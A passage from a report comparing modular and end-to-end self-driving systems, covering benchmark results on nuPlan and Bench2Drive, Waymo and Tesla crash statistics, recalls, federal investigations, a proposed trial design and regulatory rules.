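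A more serious objection is that the rule relies on correct perception. A car approaching a stopped truck at the same speed needs 65.4 meters. If the perception software misses the truck, RSS has no distance to enforce, and if it puts the truck 15 meters too far away, the car starts braking 15 meters too late. RSS can check the trajectory of an end-to-end network as easily as that of a pipeline, but if it takes its list of objects from the network, it misses the same objects the network does.

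### Rules against learning in simulation

nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving in four cities, gave explicit rules their clearest victory. A planner controls one car for 15 seconds at a time, and the simulator scores it from 0 to 100 on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues won the benchmark's 2023 competition, and explained why in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*.

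The rule-based planner PDM-Closed starts from the center line of the lane and a standard formula for following the car ahead. It combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to produce 15 candidate paths. It simulates each path a few seconds ahead, scores them and drives the best one. In simulations where the other cars could react, PDM-Closed scored 92, while the three learned planners it was compared with scored 50, 55 and 72.

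The same paper shows how misleading the older, open-loop tests can be. These tests measure how closely a planned path matches what the human driver did, without letting the planner drive. PDM-Closed scored 42 on the open-loop test. The best score, 86, went to a small network that received the lane's center line and the car's recent motion, but no information about other vehicles. That network scored 54 when it had to drive.

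PDM-Closed had two advantages that a real car lacks. nuPlan gives every planner a finished list of the objects around it, so perception errors have little effect on the results. PDM-Closed also ranks its candidate trajectories by criteria very similar to the ones the benchmark uses for scoring.

Learned planners have since caught up on this benchmark, most clearly when they also use rules. In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025), Zheng, Liang and colleagues tested one network with and without a rule-based step that adjusts its path and picks the best variant. These are the scores with reactive traffic:

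| Planner | Standard scenarios | Hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules only) | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned only) | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with the rule-based step | 92.9 | 82.0 |

The last two rows use the same network, so comparing them gives good evidence about the effect of the rules. On standard scenarios the combination is barely better than rules alone, but on the hard ones it beats both the rules and the network used alone. However, the rule-based step again resembles the benchmark's scoring and again has a correct object list to work from. In a real car, some of the gain would depend on how accurate that list is.

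End-to-end networks that start from camera images need a different test. Bench2Drive runs them in CARLA, a driving simulator, and scores them on the share of the route they complete, with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. UniAD scored about 46 out of 100 in the benchmark's updated 2024 results. SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, scored 85 in 2025, and a network trained with the LEAD method then reached 95, both without an independent checker on their final output.

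The networks still depended partly on rules. In CARLA, researchers usually train a network to imitate an automatic expert, often a rule-based program with perfect information about the scene. If the expert brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a van, the network learns nothing useful, because it can't see the cyclist. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes how LEAD improved on this by limiting the expert to decisions that the network could make from its own cameras. The improvement therefore came from better training examples and didn't require a narrower interface.

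The survey also warns against drawing strong conclusions from any one benchmark. NAVSIM uses recordings of real driving, but the other road users don't react to the planner, while Bench2Drive has road users that react but runs in the CARLA simulator. The two benchmarks rank some planners in a different order. On a third benchmark, Fail2Drive, strong models can perform much worse when researchers slightly change a familiar scenario.

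The simulations support adding rules to a learned planner when the rules have accurate information. They don't show how much an outside check helps when the car has to detect objects itself. The closest evidence is that UniAD's final correction step lowered its collision rate, but the test was open-loop and the correction relied on the network's own predictions.

### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel. Waymo publishes crash rates for those miles next to the rates of human drivers in the same cities:

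| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row represents about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault. The reduction was largest in crashes that a careful driver can do most to avoid. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected. They had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 169 expected, and in many of the 88, another driver probably ran into the Waymo car.

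The company calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. It adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to police, using a national estimate that may not fit every city. It doesn't correct the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes in this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. It can't adjust for the time of day. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison is with average driving, and a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard.

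*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, reached a similar overall conclusion by a different method. Driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a scrape, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes involving cars from Waymo and other companies, they judged that 22% would or might have led to a call.

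On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other drivers ran into them 40% less often. The judgments were subjective, although at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. The mileage data came from Waymo because no other company published enough for the comparison.

Estimates of how much Waymo reduces crashes depend heavily on the method. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports crash rates lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two sets of figures cover different years and kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo with drivers across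 the whole urban area, which is probably easier to drive in than the dense streets where Waymo concentrated.

IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That is a fair reading, because both studies leave out freeways and neither counts dangerous behavior that didn't end in a crash.

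### Thirteen cars in construction zones

Some of that behavior appears in Waymo's recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars that can drive on freeways without a driver. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven more cars entered construction zones in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones that closed a lane.

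Waymo said the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first is a perception failure and the second a planning failure, and the public record doesn't show how many cars had each. The repair improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Every driverless car had the new software by June 29, but closed freeway lanes were again among the reasons for Waymo's recall in November.

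The mistaken priority resembles the fault that caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses. The flooding recall also involved cars that might not respond to a danger they had detected, in this case by failing to stop for water (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

The recall report on construction zones doesn't mention the validation layer, so it isn't clear whether those cars had it. It might not have helped, because a checker that doesn't recognize a closed lane would accept a smooth path between two cones as legal.

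### Tesla's crash record

Tesla's robotaxis have driven far fewer miles, and the company publishes less about them. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla's head of AI told investors the robotaxis had covered more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents". Tesla itself decided what counted as notable, and federal crash reports include three driverless Tesla robotaxi crashes in each month from May to July.

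That count comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from the newsletter of an analyst who is very critical of Tesla. It reports nine more driverless crashes in August and six in September, for a total of 24 in nearly 2 million miles. Another 19 crashes had happened with a safety monitor in the car.

The headline claim that the robotaxis have become less safe is doubtful. If the 380,000 miles were driven by the end of June, the robotaxis had six driverless crashes over that distance, or about 16 per million miles. In the next three months they had 18 crashes in roughly 1.6 million miles, or about 11 per million. The monthly count rose because the cars drove much more. With numbers this small, the apparent improvement in the crash rate could be chance.

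Those 11 or 16 crashes per million miles aren't comparable to Waymo's 0.67, because they include minor crashes and Waymo's figure counts only crashes with injuries. At least one of Tesla's driverless crashes put someone in hospital. If that was the only one with an injury, Tesla's injury crash rate is about 0.5 per million miles, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 2.8, so its robotaxis could be much safer than Waymo's cars or several times more dangerous.

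Motorhead also found five Tesla crashes in which a remote operator had taken over the steering. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, described a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. Because a person was steering, the five crashes are weak evidence of how well Tesla's network drives, but in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself.

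Tesla has also begun a service with the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi. In *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, Loynds (2026) reports eight crashes in the first two months. Without the distance driven, that count does not give a crash rate.

Supervised FSD has many more miles and crashes on record, but a person was supposed to be watching the road. Motorhead counted 950 crashes with airbags deployed while Tesla's driver assistance was in use from January to September 2026. Freeway crashes rose 160% in a year, and other crashes rose 186%. Tesla's executives have claimed a car using FSD is ten times safer than one with a human driver.

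Two US senators challenged this claim in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, drawing largely on a Reuters investigation. The letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), makes these objections:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its fairly new cars with all the cars on American roads, which are older and have fewer safety features.
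- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A driver who grabs the wheel ten seconds before a crash to correct the car's mistake would drop out of Tesla's figures.
- A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla.

All four would make FSD look safer than it is. Correcting them would shrink the claimed advantage by an unknown amount, so they don't show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver.

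### Open investigations

NHTSA's most advanced investigation of FSD concerns poor visibility. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal, in conditions such as sun glare and dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software didn't detect that the cameras were impaired, or didn't warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine listed crashes. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall.

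The fatal crash doesn't count against end-to-end driving, because it happened in November 2023, before Tesla released the end-to-end version 12. Tesla had been dropping radar and relying only on cameras since mid-2021, and a modular pipeline with the same cameras would have had to handle the same glare.

Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site, counted three NHTSA investigations of FSD at the time of that upgrade. The other two concerned traffic violations and crash reporting. Waymo is also under investigation over whether its school-bus repair worked.

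### Why the records don't rank the architectures

Waymo has the better-documented record and Tesla the more fully end-to-end system. But the two services differ in nearly everything else that affects safety:

| | Waymo | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Detailed maps | Yes, updated continuously | Not relied on |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million by June 2026 | Nearly 2 million by September 2026 |
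| Human help | Remote assistants advise the car | Remote operators can drive the car |
| Published mileage | By city | Occasional totals |

Sensors, maps, operating area and remote assistance could each affect the crash record more than the architecture does. Lidar measures distance directly and works in the dark, so it would help an end-to-end network as well as a pipeline. A map can show a stop sign that is hidden behind a tree. A company that starts on wide, quiet streets will have fewer crashes than one that starts in central San Francisco. A remote driver can prevent some crashes and cause others.

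Reporting rules further limit comparisons. NHTSA doesn't require companies to disclose how far their cars have driven, so outsiders often can't calculate a crash rate. The senators also complain that Tesla routinely withholds details of FSD crashes as confidential. In June 2025 the agency raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes, so counts from before and after that date can't be compared directly.

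Even Waymo's 271 million miles don't reflect a single architecture, because they cover years in which the company was replacing small modules with large models. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analyzed the Cruise crash, told Yoshida that a Waymo car with end-to-end software would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that the old safety data still applied would be suspect. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, suggested in the same article that videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic might be a sign that Waymo was already using end-to-end software. She was guessing, and Waymo's spokesperson said only that pure end-to-end models weren't enough.

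### A comparison that would isolate the architecture

A company could separate the effects of a narrow interface and an independent checker by changing only the software. It would build two planners of similar size for the same type of car, using the same sensors, maps and training recordings. The first planner would receive only a list of objects and a map (the narrow interface). The second would also receive hidden vectors from the perception network. The company would test each planner with and without the same checker. Comparing the four versions would also show whether the checker helps one planner more than the other.

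The company would then assign the versions to cars at random each day, and all the cars would drive in the same area under the same rules for remote help. People who didn't know which version was driving would classify the crashes.

Such a trial would have to be very large. If one version had Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and another had 30% fewer, each would have to drive about 224 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Their combined mileage would be well over Waymo's entire record. If the second version had half the crash rate of the first, each would need about 73 million miles.

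Removing a checker from cars that carry the public would also be hard to justify. The company could instead run the checker silently in some cars with safety drivers, record what it would have blocked, and replay those moments in simulation. It could also compare near misses and traffic violations, which are much more common than injuries. These are weaker evidence than injuries, because a version with fewer hard stops doesn't necessarily have fewer serious crashes. But they could rule out large differences within months, and a company with Waymo's simulator and fleet could make these comparisons now.

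### What regulators ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo prepares one before it releases a new configuration, and says it later uses crash statistics to check that process. US federal law doesn't require a safety case. A company can generally put a driverless car on the road without NHTSA's approval if the car meets the ordinary safety standards, though some states, including California, require permits. NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls.

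In Europe, automated vehicles need approval before they can be used on the road. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires the manufacturer to document its safety concept and support it with a hazard analysis, using methods such as FMEA, fault trees and STPA, which the regulation suggests but does not require. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard at that of a careful and competent human driver. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover.

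None of these requires a modular or an end-to-end design. They may still favor modules in practice, because a manufacturer has to explain what each part of the system does and how it can fail, which is easier when the parts have separate jobs. A company with a single network can meet some of the same demands by adding an independent checker whose task it can describe exactly. With either design, the company would still need evidence from the whole car.

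The senators asked NHTSA to require reporting of mileage, road type, operating conditions, the methods behind any public safety claim, and incidents such as passing a school bus. Teoh and colleagues also want better national data, partly because reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. Those changes would let outsiders compare companies fairly. To compare architectures, they would also need to know which software version each car was running and what inputs its planner received, and the senators' list doesn't include either.
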